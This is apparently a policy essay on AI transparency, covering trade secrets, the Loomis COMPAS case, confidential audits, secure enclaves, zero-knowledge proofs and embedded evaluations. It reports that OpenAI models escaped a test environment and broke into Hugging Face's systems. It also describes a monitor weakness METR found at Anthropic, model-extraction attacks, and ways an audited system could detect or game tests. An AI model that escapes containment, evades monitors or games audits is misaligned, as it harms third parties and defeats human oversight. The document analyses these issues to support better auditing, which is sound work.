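Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a worry about a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Suppose the new method splits a passage into 400 tokens instead of 500. A model that predicts the whole passage equally well would then have an average loss per token of 2.5 instead of 2.0, because the same total loss is divided by fewer tokens. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, its chart could hide some of the earlier progress and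 make the later acceleration look sharper than it was.

This was a much better debate than outsiders can usually have about a company's internals. OpenAI had released measurements, so people could recalculate the trend and propose other explanations. But they couldn't check the measurements, since the test used OpenAI's private code. They also couldn't plot loss against the computing power used in training, as Raschka wanted, because OpenAI hadn't released those figures.

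The data are relevant to safety because Pachocki wants companies to use loss to set common limits on how fast they advance, but critics can learn very little from them about how a model treats people. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's own loss record, and noted that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A model learns to be helpful, honest and harmless during that later stage, so loss leaves out much of what ethicists would want to examine. Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

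OpenAI could release equally precise data on fairness. For each version of ChatGPT, for example, it could publish how often its age-prediction program mistakes adults for minors, broken down by group. Critics could then see whether one group was getting the stricter answers more often and whether the gap was closing, although they would still have to trust OpenAI's count.

### Longer disclosures can tell people less

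Wan and colleagues found that companies' answers to the Index grew longer over three years. Some of the extra text gives useful detail, but some only explains why detail is missing. For 27 of the 100 questions, Anthropic's entry is the same sentence stating that the information is proprietary. AI21 Labs once gave figures for the energy used and carbon emitted in training its model. In 2025 it gave a longer answer saying that its computing providers have sustainability programmes, which gives critics nothing to check.

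Even a precise figure can mislead if readers don't know how the company calculated it. Meta reported that training Llama 4 emitted the equivalent of 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide by one method and 0 tons by another. The first method counts emissions from the electricity grids where the computers ran, while the second allows for the clean energy that Meta bought to match its use. If Meta had published only the second figure, the training would have appeared to cause no emissions. Partnership on AI reports that companies measure environmental impact in different ways and calls for common standards.

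A disclosure is most useful to critics when it could help them show that the company is wrong. To do this, a published test result should usually include the model version, the number of cases the company tried and the questions. The Index now counts a test as reproducible only if the code and prompts are published. Its total score is still a rough guide, because it gives an organisation chart the same weight as a risk test. It can also miss important disclosures. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI disclosed much more than Anthropic about its product's effects on users' mental health, but OpenAI got no credit because no question covered this.

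Critics also have to find the information. For the six companies that didn't submit reports, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent repeat their search of public sources. On average, the agent found relevant material the researchers had missed on 13 questions per company, and missed material they had found on eight. If specialists overlooked this much after weeks of searching, an ordinary user has little chance of finding it. AI agents could make such searches much easier for journalists and campaigners, but the agent also returned material that only looked relevant, and it often took an expert to recognize this.

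## Which reasons for secrecy hold up?

Some of AI companies' reasons for not publishing their internals are much better than others. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding information from the public: it could help malicious actors, or it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. But in the same announcement Anthropic promises outside evaluators deep access to its information, so a good reason for keeping something from the public may not justify keeping it from an auditor.

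### What counts as a trade secret

Almost any business or technical information can be a trade secret under the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), a section of American federal law. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, an instruction for juries in federal courts in the western United States, sets three requirements. The information must be secret, meaning that people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The secrecy itself must also give the information economic value.

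Secrecy is clearly justified for the weights of a closed model. OpenAI guards the weights of GPT-6 Astra, nobody can work them out from the chatbot's answers, and a rival who had them could sell the same service without paying to train the model. Secrecy is also justified for an unusually good training method, and it might be for a list of failed experiments, since a competitor could avoid repeating them.

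Findings of harm fit the test badly. Suppose OpenAI's own tests showed that ChatGPT gives women worse career advice. An outsider could discover this by sending requests that differ only in the user's gender, and under the statute, reverse engineering (working out how a product behaves by examining it) is not an improper means. The secret would still be worth money to OpenAI, but mostly because customers might leave if they knew. A company could reply that a rival would profit from advertising the fault, and the statute's wording leaves some room for that argument.

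The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), which concerned health and safety data that a pesticide maker had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. The court accepted that the data could be trade secrets, and that the government might owe Monsanto compensation for publishing some of them. But it added in a footnote that a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives its owner over competitors. If publication reveals a product's harmful side effects and sales fall, the lost profit "cannot constitute the taking of a trade secret". An AI company that lost customers because a published test showed bias would be in much the same position.

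The footnote is about compensation, so it doesn't settle every dispute over what companies may withhold. A detailed test report can also contain both a finding and a valuable method. The pesticide law in the Monsanto case separated the two sensibly. It made safety test results available to the public but generally did not let the agency reveal manufacturing processes, unless the agency decided that people needed the information to avoid an unreasonable risk. An AI company could similarly publish its error rates for each group of users and withhold its training code.

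Trade-secret law gives companies little reason to refuse confidential access. A company keeps the law's protection when it shares a secret with someone who has a duty to keep it confidential, as its own engineers do. But it still has to trust the recipient to comply.

### Claims that go too far

Critics complain that companies claim secrecy for much more than their competitors could use. Archived guidance in the U.S. Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three* calls the legal definition of a trade secret "very broad", and the company is usually the first to decide what falls under it. Outsiders can't easily dispute its decision because they haven't seen the information.

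The legal scholar Kapczynski argues in the *UC Davis Law Review* that older American cases support much narrower protection for trade secrets. On this reading, governments can make companies disclose secrets as a condition of selling a product whenever the information helps people understand what the product is. Examples include the algorithms behind social media feeds and companies' private data about the risks of consumer goods. The principle seems right for risk data. But weights and training code also help explain a chatbot, so it needs a limit, perhaps like the one in the pesticide law.

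California requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, and Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's argument that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". That is plausible for a full list of sources, because a rival could copy a good selection, but IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* describes the requirement as a high-level summary. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) says that an illustrator might learn where a dataset came from and when the company collected it, but that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

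A rival probably could not build much from a summary as general as the one OpenAI wrote for GPT-6 Astra under a similar EU rule. Still, the courts have not settled the California case. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that in March the judge refused to suspend the law, finding a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win but not that it was likely to. An appeal court heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28.

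### A prison sentence and a secret formula

Secrecy can matter far more to the person a system is used to judge than to the company's competitors. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending that ProPublica later investigated, rated him as high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited this rating, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, in refusing probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

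Northpointe, which made COMPAS, treated the tool's formula as a trade secret and would not reveal how it weighed a defendant's answers. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) sets out Loomis's argument that he had a constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information, and could not check the score's accuracy without knowing how COMPAS calculated it. He also objected that the score described a group rather than him, and that it took gender into account. His expert witness testified that the judge didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the developer had said he didn't design the tool for sentencing.

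All seven justices ruled against Loomis. They reasoned that he could check the 21 questions and answers in the report, such as how often the police had arrested him, and could argue that the score was wrong. The judge had seen the same copy of the report as Loomis, and had said the sentence would have been the same without the score. But the justices barred judges from using COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender could live safely under supervision.

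They also required any report containing a COMPAS score to give judges four warnings:

- The company has relied on trade secrecy to avoid revealing how the tool weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study to check it on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether it rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high risk.
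- Users must keep monitoring and adjusting such tools as populations change.

In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

The Wisconsin court's answer works much better for wrong inputs than for a wrong formula. If the report had listed 12 arrests instead of 2, Loomis could have corrected the number, but he could not have shown how much the correction should lower his score. The judge didn't know the formula either, which made the procedure more even-handed but the score no more accurate. The warnings give judges a reason to be careful but no way to work out how far to discount a particular score. A court could instead let a defence expert examine such a formula under a secrecy order, without revealing it to Northpointe's competitors.

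The Court of Justice of the European Union has since taken a similar approach in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of which personal data the scoring company had used and how. The customer had to be able to understand the explanation, so handing over the algorithm would not be enough. National law can't automatically put trade secrets ahead of the customer's right to an explanation. If the scoring company believes that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

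The European ruling shows that a court can take a trade secret seriously without leaving the person affected to rely on the company's word. It doesn't show that Wisconsin's judges misread their own constitution, because the two cases involved different legal rights.

### What rivals can already learn

Rivals can learn something about a closed model without a leak by paying to query it. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used ordinary queries to recover the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a clue to its overall size, and estimated that its final layer would cost under $2,000 to recover. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make this harder.

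Other researchers copied what a model does rather than its weights. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes inexpensive copies of OpenAI and Cohere's commercial models for turning text into numbers that search engines can use. Goyal and colleagues add that people can use query access to distil leading language models, which means training a new model on their answers.

Companies are therefore right that even limited access leaks some information. But the final layer is a small part of a model, and nobody could run GPT-3.5 Turbo with it alone. These leaks also came through services that companies sell to the public, so turning away an auditor would do little to stop them. The risk is a better reason to limit grey-box access, because the method of Carlini and colleagues depended on services that gave users some information about, or control over, word probabilities. Withdrawing those features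 from everyone would also take a useful tool from honest auditors, but a company could keep them available to auditors it has vetted.

Weights and training methods are different, because a rival can't get them by buying a subscription. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with talks between evaluators and the companies, that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators working inside could take proprietary information to competitors. This fear is reasonable, because someone who assesses several companies will learn how each trains its models and may find it hard not to use one company's idea when advising another.

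Trade secret law gives a company only limited help once information leaks. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, facts an employee has memorised can be trade secrets, but a company still has to show that someone misused them. In June 2026, a judge dismissed xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI over information from former xAI staff. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its secrets. The ruling doesn't show that secrets leaked, but it helps explain why a company might prefer preventing leaks to suing afterwards.

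Companies already run the risk that their own engineers will leak trade secrets. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* describes companies turning to lawsuits against competitors and former employees as they compete fiercely for engineers. They keep hiring because they need the staff, and they manage the risk with contracts and security. They could manage the risk from evaluators the same way.

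Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators have discussed having company staff watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The second measure seems better, even though it would reduce the number of evaluators available, because an observer from the company could make its employees reluctant to speak frankly.

Secrecy is harder to judge when the same fact is both a valuable secret and evidence of danger. If a new training method made a model more capable and also taught it to hide its mistakes, an evaluator could hardly explain the danger without mentioning the method. Reuters' source says such overlaps lead to arguments and redactions. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that OpenAI says reviewers can disclose when the company has made large cuts. That would at least warn readers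 that something is missing.

### The people in the data

Privacy is probably the best reason for keeping chat logs from the public. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and a company has no right to give up their privacy to look more open. The same reason applies to personal information in the training data.

It may also cover the weights, because a model can memorise parts of what it was trained on. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract the text of books from four commercial models. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, while GPT-4.1 produced 4.0%. They extracted much of the novel from two of the models without having to get round any safeguards. Most of their attempts on 11 copyrighted books yielded 10% or less.

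These results show that a company can keep its dataset secret and still reveal parts of it by selling access to the model. But copies and quotations of a famous novel probably appear many times in training data, so we can't infer from these results how often a model would repeat a private person's address that appeared there once.

Privacy doesn't justify withholding a company's policies or the number of times its filters failed. It is a more reasonable objection to giving an auditor confidential access to logs, since another stranger would be reading users' chats. But the auditor often doesn't need to read them, because she could run an automated analysis on the company's computers and take away only the totals, much as OpenAI's researchers did in their study of stereotypes.

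### Attackers and people who game the rules

The risk of misuse is a strong argument against publishing the weights of a dangerous model. Anyone who has them can train away its refusals, and the company can't recall the copies. The argument also applies to the working details of safeguards and to any flaw the company hasn't yet fixed. It doesn't apply to most evidence about fairness, because an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that a chatbot gives women worse advice.

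Secrecy about a flaw can often be temporary. Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing their method. Ahmed and colleagues gave companies 90 days' notice and then published, although their procedure still worked on some of the systems. A fixed delay gives a company time to protect its users but doesn't let it hide the flaw indefinitely.

The risk of attack is a much weaker reason for refusing confidential access. Each extra copy of the weights gives attackers another chance to steal them, so evaluators should work on the company's computers instead of taking a copy.

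Gaming is a narrower worry, because people who exploit a known rule may only want a better result for themselves. A teenager who knew which signals make ChatGPT treat a user as under 18 could try to avoid them, so OpenAI has a good reason to keep the signals private, but not the program's error rates. Gaming is little worry when people can't change the facts a system uses. COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, and a defendant who learned the formula could not reduce his number of past arrests.

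Companies can also game an audit, so an auditor may need to keep her test questions secret from them. But the risk of gaming is a weak reason to withhold a company's detection rules from a regulator, who has no wish to evade them.

### Fear of lawsuits

Anthropic does not mention lawsuits among its reasons for secrecy, but information about internals can affect who wins them. Ahmed and colleagues describe two American cases in which judges found that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, a lawful exception to copyright, within limits. Both judges noted that the authors who sued had not brought compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books. A German court has held that both memorising a text in a model and reproducing it in the model's output can infringe copyright, though the ruling is under appeal. A company that knew its model could reproduce whole novels would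 have a clear financial reason not to disclose it.

A company could give this reason for withholding almost any internal record, from the sources of training data to emails about a known fault. It is a poor justification, since the public has no interest in helping a company avoid paying for harm it unlawfully caused. The Monsanto footnote rests on a similar distinction between losing an edge over competitors and losing money because people have learned the truth about a product.

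A better version of the argument is that forcing companies to publish every result could lead them to run fewer tests for bias, because someone may later use the records against them. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring the tests, or by stopping courts from treating the decision to run a test as an admission of fault. Confidential access carries some of the same risk, because a court might order an auditor to hand over her files. This risk may justify protecting a company's legal advice, but it is a weak reason for hiding test results from an auditor.

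The legitimate interest behind each of these reasons could be protected with less secrecy than a general refusal of access involves. Some of these protections depend partly on technical methods for checking a system without exposing it.

| Reason | Internals covered | Least restrictive remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Weights, code, training methods, detailed choices of data | Publish findings about the product, and show the rest to an auditor, regulator or court that must keep it secret |
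| Copying by rivals | Weights, training methods, word probabilities, very large numbers of answers | Give vetted auditors the access they need, and bar them from working for a rival at the same time |
| Privacy | Chat logs, personal information in training data, and sometimes weights | Let auditors analyse the records on the company's computers and take away only totals |
| Misuse by attackers | Weights, working details of safeguards, unrepaired flaws | Keep the weights on the company's computers, and publish flaws after a fixed delay |
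| Gaming of known rules | Detection signals, thresholds, test questions | Publish the rules and error rates, and show the signals only to auditors or regulators |
| Exposure to lawsuits | Potentially any record of harm or of how the company obtained data | Require testing, and protect legal advice and the decision to test, but not the results |

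## Can a system be checked without revealing its secrets?

A company with good reasons to keep its weights or logs secret may still be able to let an auditor test them. The auditor can work through a restricted connection to the company's servers, the two can put their material into a sealed computer, or the company can prove mathematically that a result is correct. These arrangements differ mainly in whom the auditor and the public have to trust.

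### Sending requests to the company's servers

In structured access, the model stays on the company's servers, and the auditor uses an interface that allows some operations and blocks others. Suppose she wants to know whether a chatbot infers its users' gender. She submits 1,000 conversations and asks for the activations of one layer. The server checks that her account permits this, runs the model and returns the activations, but not the model's weights. She then trains a classifier on the activations.

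For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers, some of whom had dropped projects because they could not get suitable access. They recommend that companies build a "research API" for sufficiently trusted researchers. It would identify the exact model version, show word probabilities, keep old versions available and let researchers fine-tune a model. It would also offer related models that differ in size or training, which could help outsiders look for changes like the one OpenAI's staff found, a decrease in gender stereotypes during reinforcement learning.

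The main advantage of structured access is that the auditor can follow up a surprising answer with another question. But she has to trust the company not to make the results look fairer than they are, and the company can watch everything she does.

### The auditor has secrets too

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that most proposals for secure audits protect the company's model and neglect the auditor's tests. They define the problem with sets. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to hide and R_E what the evaluator needs from the owner. Let P_E be what the evaluator wants to hide and R_M what the owner needs from the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when both pairs overlap:

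P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The evaluator may need activations that the owner considers secret. The owner may want to watch her work to make sure she keeps to the agreed limits, but would then see her test questions.

The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and kept their fully private set off the company's servers, so that their best questions would stay out of training data. A company can promise not to log an evaluator's requests, but the evaluator may have no way to check.

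An auditor's scoring method can also need protection. Bucknall and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose cars detected official emissions tests from the steering wheel's position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. An AI company would not need such elaborate detection, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the system throughout.

One objection is that secret tests are hard to scrutinise. Bucknall and colleagues find this compelling, and suggest that an accreditation body could vet evaluators. That doesn't seem enough for tests of fairness. People disagreed about COMPAS because they disagreed about what fairness meant, and they couldn't have had that argument if ProPublica had kept its measure secret. An auditor could publish her measure before testing and her questions once she has finished using them.

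Companies can also say that they could help more if they knew what the auditor was doing. Anthropic said after an early audit that it could have helped the evaluators find more. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a company can give evaluators more information about the model without seeing their tests. The evaluators might waste some time rediscovering what the company already knows, but their independence seems worth the lost time.

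### A sealed computer

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one to hide each side's material from the other:

1. The enclave starts up with software that anyone can inspect. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies this software, and both sides check it.
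2. The company encrypts its model and the auditor encrypts her test program and questions, so that only the enclave can read them.
3. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the tests and releases one overall result.
4. The chip signs a second statement that ties the result to this model and these tests, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

The company can later serve the model from an enclave too. A user's software can then check that an answer came from the model in the log.

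Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a version of Llama 3.1 that has 8 billion weights, compressed to fit the enclave's limited memory. The enclave ran on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second at $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU) without an enclave. The researchers expect an enclave on a suitable GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use, which would be cheap enough for an audit. The model also scored lower on a general knowledge test, 51.4% instead of 58.9%, partly because of the compression. An auditor would therefore want to test the version that customers use.

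The AI company and the auditor both have to trust the enclave's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. This makes the result harder to fake but the secrets easier to steal, since breaking any one enclave would expose them. The AI company also has to accept that it can't read the auditor's program. In this design, the auditor first agrees on the program with a regulator, and the audit reports one overall score, which leaves little room to smuggle out the model's weights.

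### A fingerprint and a proof

With cryptographic proofs, the auditor doesn't have to trust the company or a chipmaker. The company publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes its model without revealing it, and later proves that a result came from the model with that fingerprint. The proof is zero-knowledge, so it reveals nothing else about the model's weights. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a system for auditing neural networks in this way. A lender could use the same method to report its approval gap:

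1. **Commit.** The lender takes its model's weights w and a secret random number r, and publishes c = H(w, r). H is a hash function, a standard procedure that turns any file into a short string. Changing a single weight changes the string completely.
2. **Receive the test cases.** The auditor publishes 2,000 invented loan applications, 1,000 from each of two groups.
3. **Run the model.** It approves 600 applications from one group and 450 from the other, a gap of 15 percentage points.
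4. **Prove the result.** The lender publishes the gap with a proof of this statement: "I know a w and an r such that H(w, r) = c, and the model with weights w produces this gap on these 2,000 applications."
5. **Check it.** Anyone can run a checking program on the fingerprint, the applications, the gap and the proof.

A calculation can be checked without seeing the numbers in it. The lender's software writes every step of the calculation into a huge table, with rules that link the entries (one entry might have to be the product of two others). It then converts the table into polynomials that satisfy a particular equation only if every rule holds. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so the checker only needs to test the equation at one random point that the lender could not predict. If d is a billion and there are 10³⁷ possible points, a false calculation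 passes with a probability of at most 1 in 10²⁸. The software also adds random numbers to the polynomials, so that the checker can't learn anything about the weights from the values at the tested point.

Suppose the lender has a fairer model, with weights w′ and a gap of only 2 points, and wants to report that gap instead. It would need a number r′ for which H(w′, r′) = c, but nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. The lender could try using w for the fingerprint and w′ for the approvals, but the statement requires the same weights in both places, so the table would break a rule and the proof would fail.

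The lender has to commit to a model before it sees the applications. Otherwise, it could train a model to treat those 2,000 people equally and commit to that one. Committing first protects this audit even though the lender then sees every test case. The auditor would have to write new cases for the next audit, because the lender could train its next model on the old ones.

### From flower photographs to 400 billion weights

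In 2024 Waiwitlikhit and colleagues could produce proofs only about small models: a simple film recommender and image classifiers with at most a few million weights. Proving one step of training on a single image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, but checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds.

The cost of an audit depended heavily on the question. Checking whether the recommender ranked an item unfairly low cost $0.42 for an estimate within 5 percentage points and $10.59 for one within 1 point. Searching training data of 1,020 flower photographs for copyrighted images cost $108, and counting demographic groups in the data would have cost the same. The most expensive audit cost $8,456 because it required training the recommender twice to see how a change would affect its suggestions. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that this is 0.07% of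 the average cost of a financial audit of an S&P 500 company, but a financial audit covers the whole company, while theirs answered one question about a small model.

Until very recently, such proofs seemed impractical for larger models. In April, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still called them computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that the model produced a given response. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a test of FlashProve on a version of Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights. The proof hides the weights and takes up about 18.8 megabytes. By default it confirms only one token of a reply, but an optional setting checks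 every token by a looser standard.

Solberg's system, Sable, covers entire replies. Sable proved a 4,096-token request to a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of 6.4 cents. At that price, proofs for the 6,000 replies needed to confirm OpenAI's figure on gender stereotypes would cost an outsider $384. She could score the replies herself, so the company would only have to prove that they came from the right model.

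Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for open-weight models, which auditors can already run themselves. Auditors can still use it to check that a company hosting an open model is running the one it advertises.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, raises two objections to FlashProve. The first is that proving takes about 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as ordinary software needs to process the same text, which is tolerable for an audit of a few thousand requests but not for every conversation with a popular chatbot. The second is that FlashProve checks a stand-in for the model. Companies normally run models with floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary with the hardware, whereas the proof concerns a version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg reports that in tests on two sets of text, the stand-in's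 first choice of next token differed from the original's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. These differences may hardly affect an average over thousands of loan decisions, but a single changed token can change what the rest of a long reply says.

A company could remove the discrepancy by serving the whole-number version to customers. Solberg built software that does this for Sable. With 32 users at once, it produced text at 79% of the speed of a common compressed format. On two standard tests, two of the models scored at most 1.7 percentage points below the originals. These losses are modest, but a company competing on speed may not accept them voluntarily.

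Proofs about training are further behind. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for models with up to 13 billion weights, but those times are for a challenge of 512 tokens, a tiny fraction of such models' training data. Nobody could yet use this method to show that a leading chatbot's training data contained no pirated books.

### What a valid proof leaves open

The lender's proof would be just as valid if the auditor had chosen a poor measure of fairness. Even if it showed a gap of zero, the lender might be choosing borrowers carefully in one group and almost at random in the other, refusing many people who would have repaid their loans. Someone has to decide which measure to use, and Kroll and colleagues conceded that cryptography can't do that.

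The proof also covers only the cases in the test. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes such certificates as showing that a model has a property on a given test dataset. If none of the 2,000 invented applicants works part-time, the proof doesn't show how the lender treats part-time workers. Using the lender's real records would help, but a commitment only stops the lender from changing them afterwards. It can't show that they were complete or true in the first place. The model could even contain a rule like Volkswagen's, one that recognises odd-looking applications and treats them generously. The lender would then have committed to the model it really uses, and its proof would be valid, but the result would be misleading.

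A lender could also commit to a fair model, pass the audit and use another model for its customers. To prevent this, the lender must also prove that some of its real decisions came from the committed model. It could commit to each decision as it makes it, and an auditor could later demand proofs for a random sample. About 300 random checks would very probably expose a lender that had used a different model for 1% of its customers. A refusal to supply a proof would have to count as a failure, because the lender couldn't produce one for a decision made with a different model.

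Checking a chatbot this way is harder, because its answers depend on more than the weights. According to Song, a provider could, for example, use a cheaper model, shorten its memory, change the hidden instructions in its system prompt or reuse old answers without users noticing. Song's design commits the provider to those instructions as well as the weights, and proves only random samples of the calculation to save money. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the work on every reply and still pass. The first version also leaves out separate classifiers, which would presumably include the program that predicts whether a ChatGPT user is under 18.

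None of these techniques helps much with questions about a company's motives. A company could prove that an email existed on a certain date, but not that it had handed over all the emails that mattered. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, the highest of which is for audits that could rule out significant deception by the company. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

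### Verifiable, but not explorable

The proof would let a rejected applicant rely on the 15-point gap without trusting the lender or the auditor. Even without following the mathematics, she could check the proof with a program from any group she trusts, and a critic could run the same check years later. Any change to the model also changes its fingerprint, so people could see when the result no longer applied to the current version.

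She still wouldn't know why the lender refused her, or whether the gap would shrink if the applicants had equal incomes. ProPublica's critics found the problem with its treatment of age by reanalysing its data, which they couldn't have done with one certified number. With a proof, every new question requires the lender's cooperation. The lender also has a legitimate reason to limit questions, because enough exact answers about individual applicants would let a rival copy the model.

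Proofs are therefore better for settling a known dispute than for discovering a new fault. They would suit Anthropic's dispute with the testers of its election answers over whether the tested system matched the public one. Finding new faults requires structured access or someone inside the company. A regulator could combine both approaches by letting auditors explore in confidence and then requiring the company to prove the findings that matter most to the public. It could also collect questions from applicants and campaigners and require the lender to answer a fixed number each year, which would stop the lender from proving only the flattering results.

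## What happens when companies let evaluators in?

In an embedded evaluation, outside evaluators work inside an AI company, usually at its offices, with access to its systems and staff. They can investigate anything that surprises them, and the company's weights and logs stay on its own computers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first one at a leading AI company to March 2026. One employee of METR, the organisation that analysed OpenAI's loss record, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's own AI agents.

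METR found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one, changing a single setting made Anthropic's software misclassify the activity of internal agents, so its monitors were much less likely to check that activity. METR described this flaw as "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Customers have no access to that infrastructure, so questioning Claude would not have exposed the flaw. Criticism of faults like this one requires access, and what evaluators can find depends on the terms the company agrees to.

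### Two ways to grade an evaluation

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a January 2026 paper with the same lead author, Jacob Charnock, describes three levels of access that a company could give outsiders who test a model for dangerous abilities.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, unfinished versions, the chain of thought, a version without refusal training, filters on or off | Word probabilities, fine-tuning, filter responses | Activations, gradients, the filters themselves |
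| Information | System prompt, topics covered in training, list and performance of safeguards, statements about the company's own tests | Detailed test methods, settings for tools | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| When it might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A large jump in ability | A model whose release depends on the result |

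Even level 1, which the paper classes as black-box, gives evaluators far more access than customers get. Companies had often given evaluators less time than level 1 requires, such as about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper says nobody had yet piloted giving outsiders white-box access to closed models, but it considers level 2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies.

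These levels suit testing what a model can do. None of them includes users' chats, interviews with staff or records of who decided what, so an evaluator with level 3 access might still not learn how a chatbot treats its users or why the company designed it that way.

Brundage and colleagues instead grade how much confidence other people can place in an auditor's conclusions. At their first level, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mostly cover one system. At the second, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's word and assess the company as a whole. The two higher levels require auditors to take even less on trust. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all developers of frontier AI, meaning models no more than about a year behind the best, and the second as a near-term goal for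 the leading companies.

An evaluation can score well on one scale and badly on the other. For example, an auditor might inspect a model's weights but be unable to confirm that customers get the same model. She has deep access, but her report gives the public little assurance about the product.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was the work of two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Goyal and colleagues, who call it the only external investigation of the breach, summarise its terms:

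- The three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices.
- They could examine only seven questions, which both sides had agreed in advance.
- They could not query the main model involved.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Being on site did help, because they could ask how OpenAI had put its datasets together and request a fuller set of transcripts when the first set proved limited.

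Six days was very little time for three people to investigate an incident on this scale. The ban on querying the main model probably limited them more, because they could read what the model had done but couldn't test their explanations by editing its instructions and running it again.

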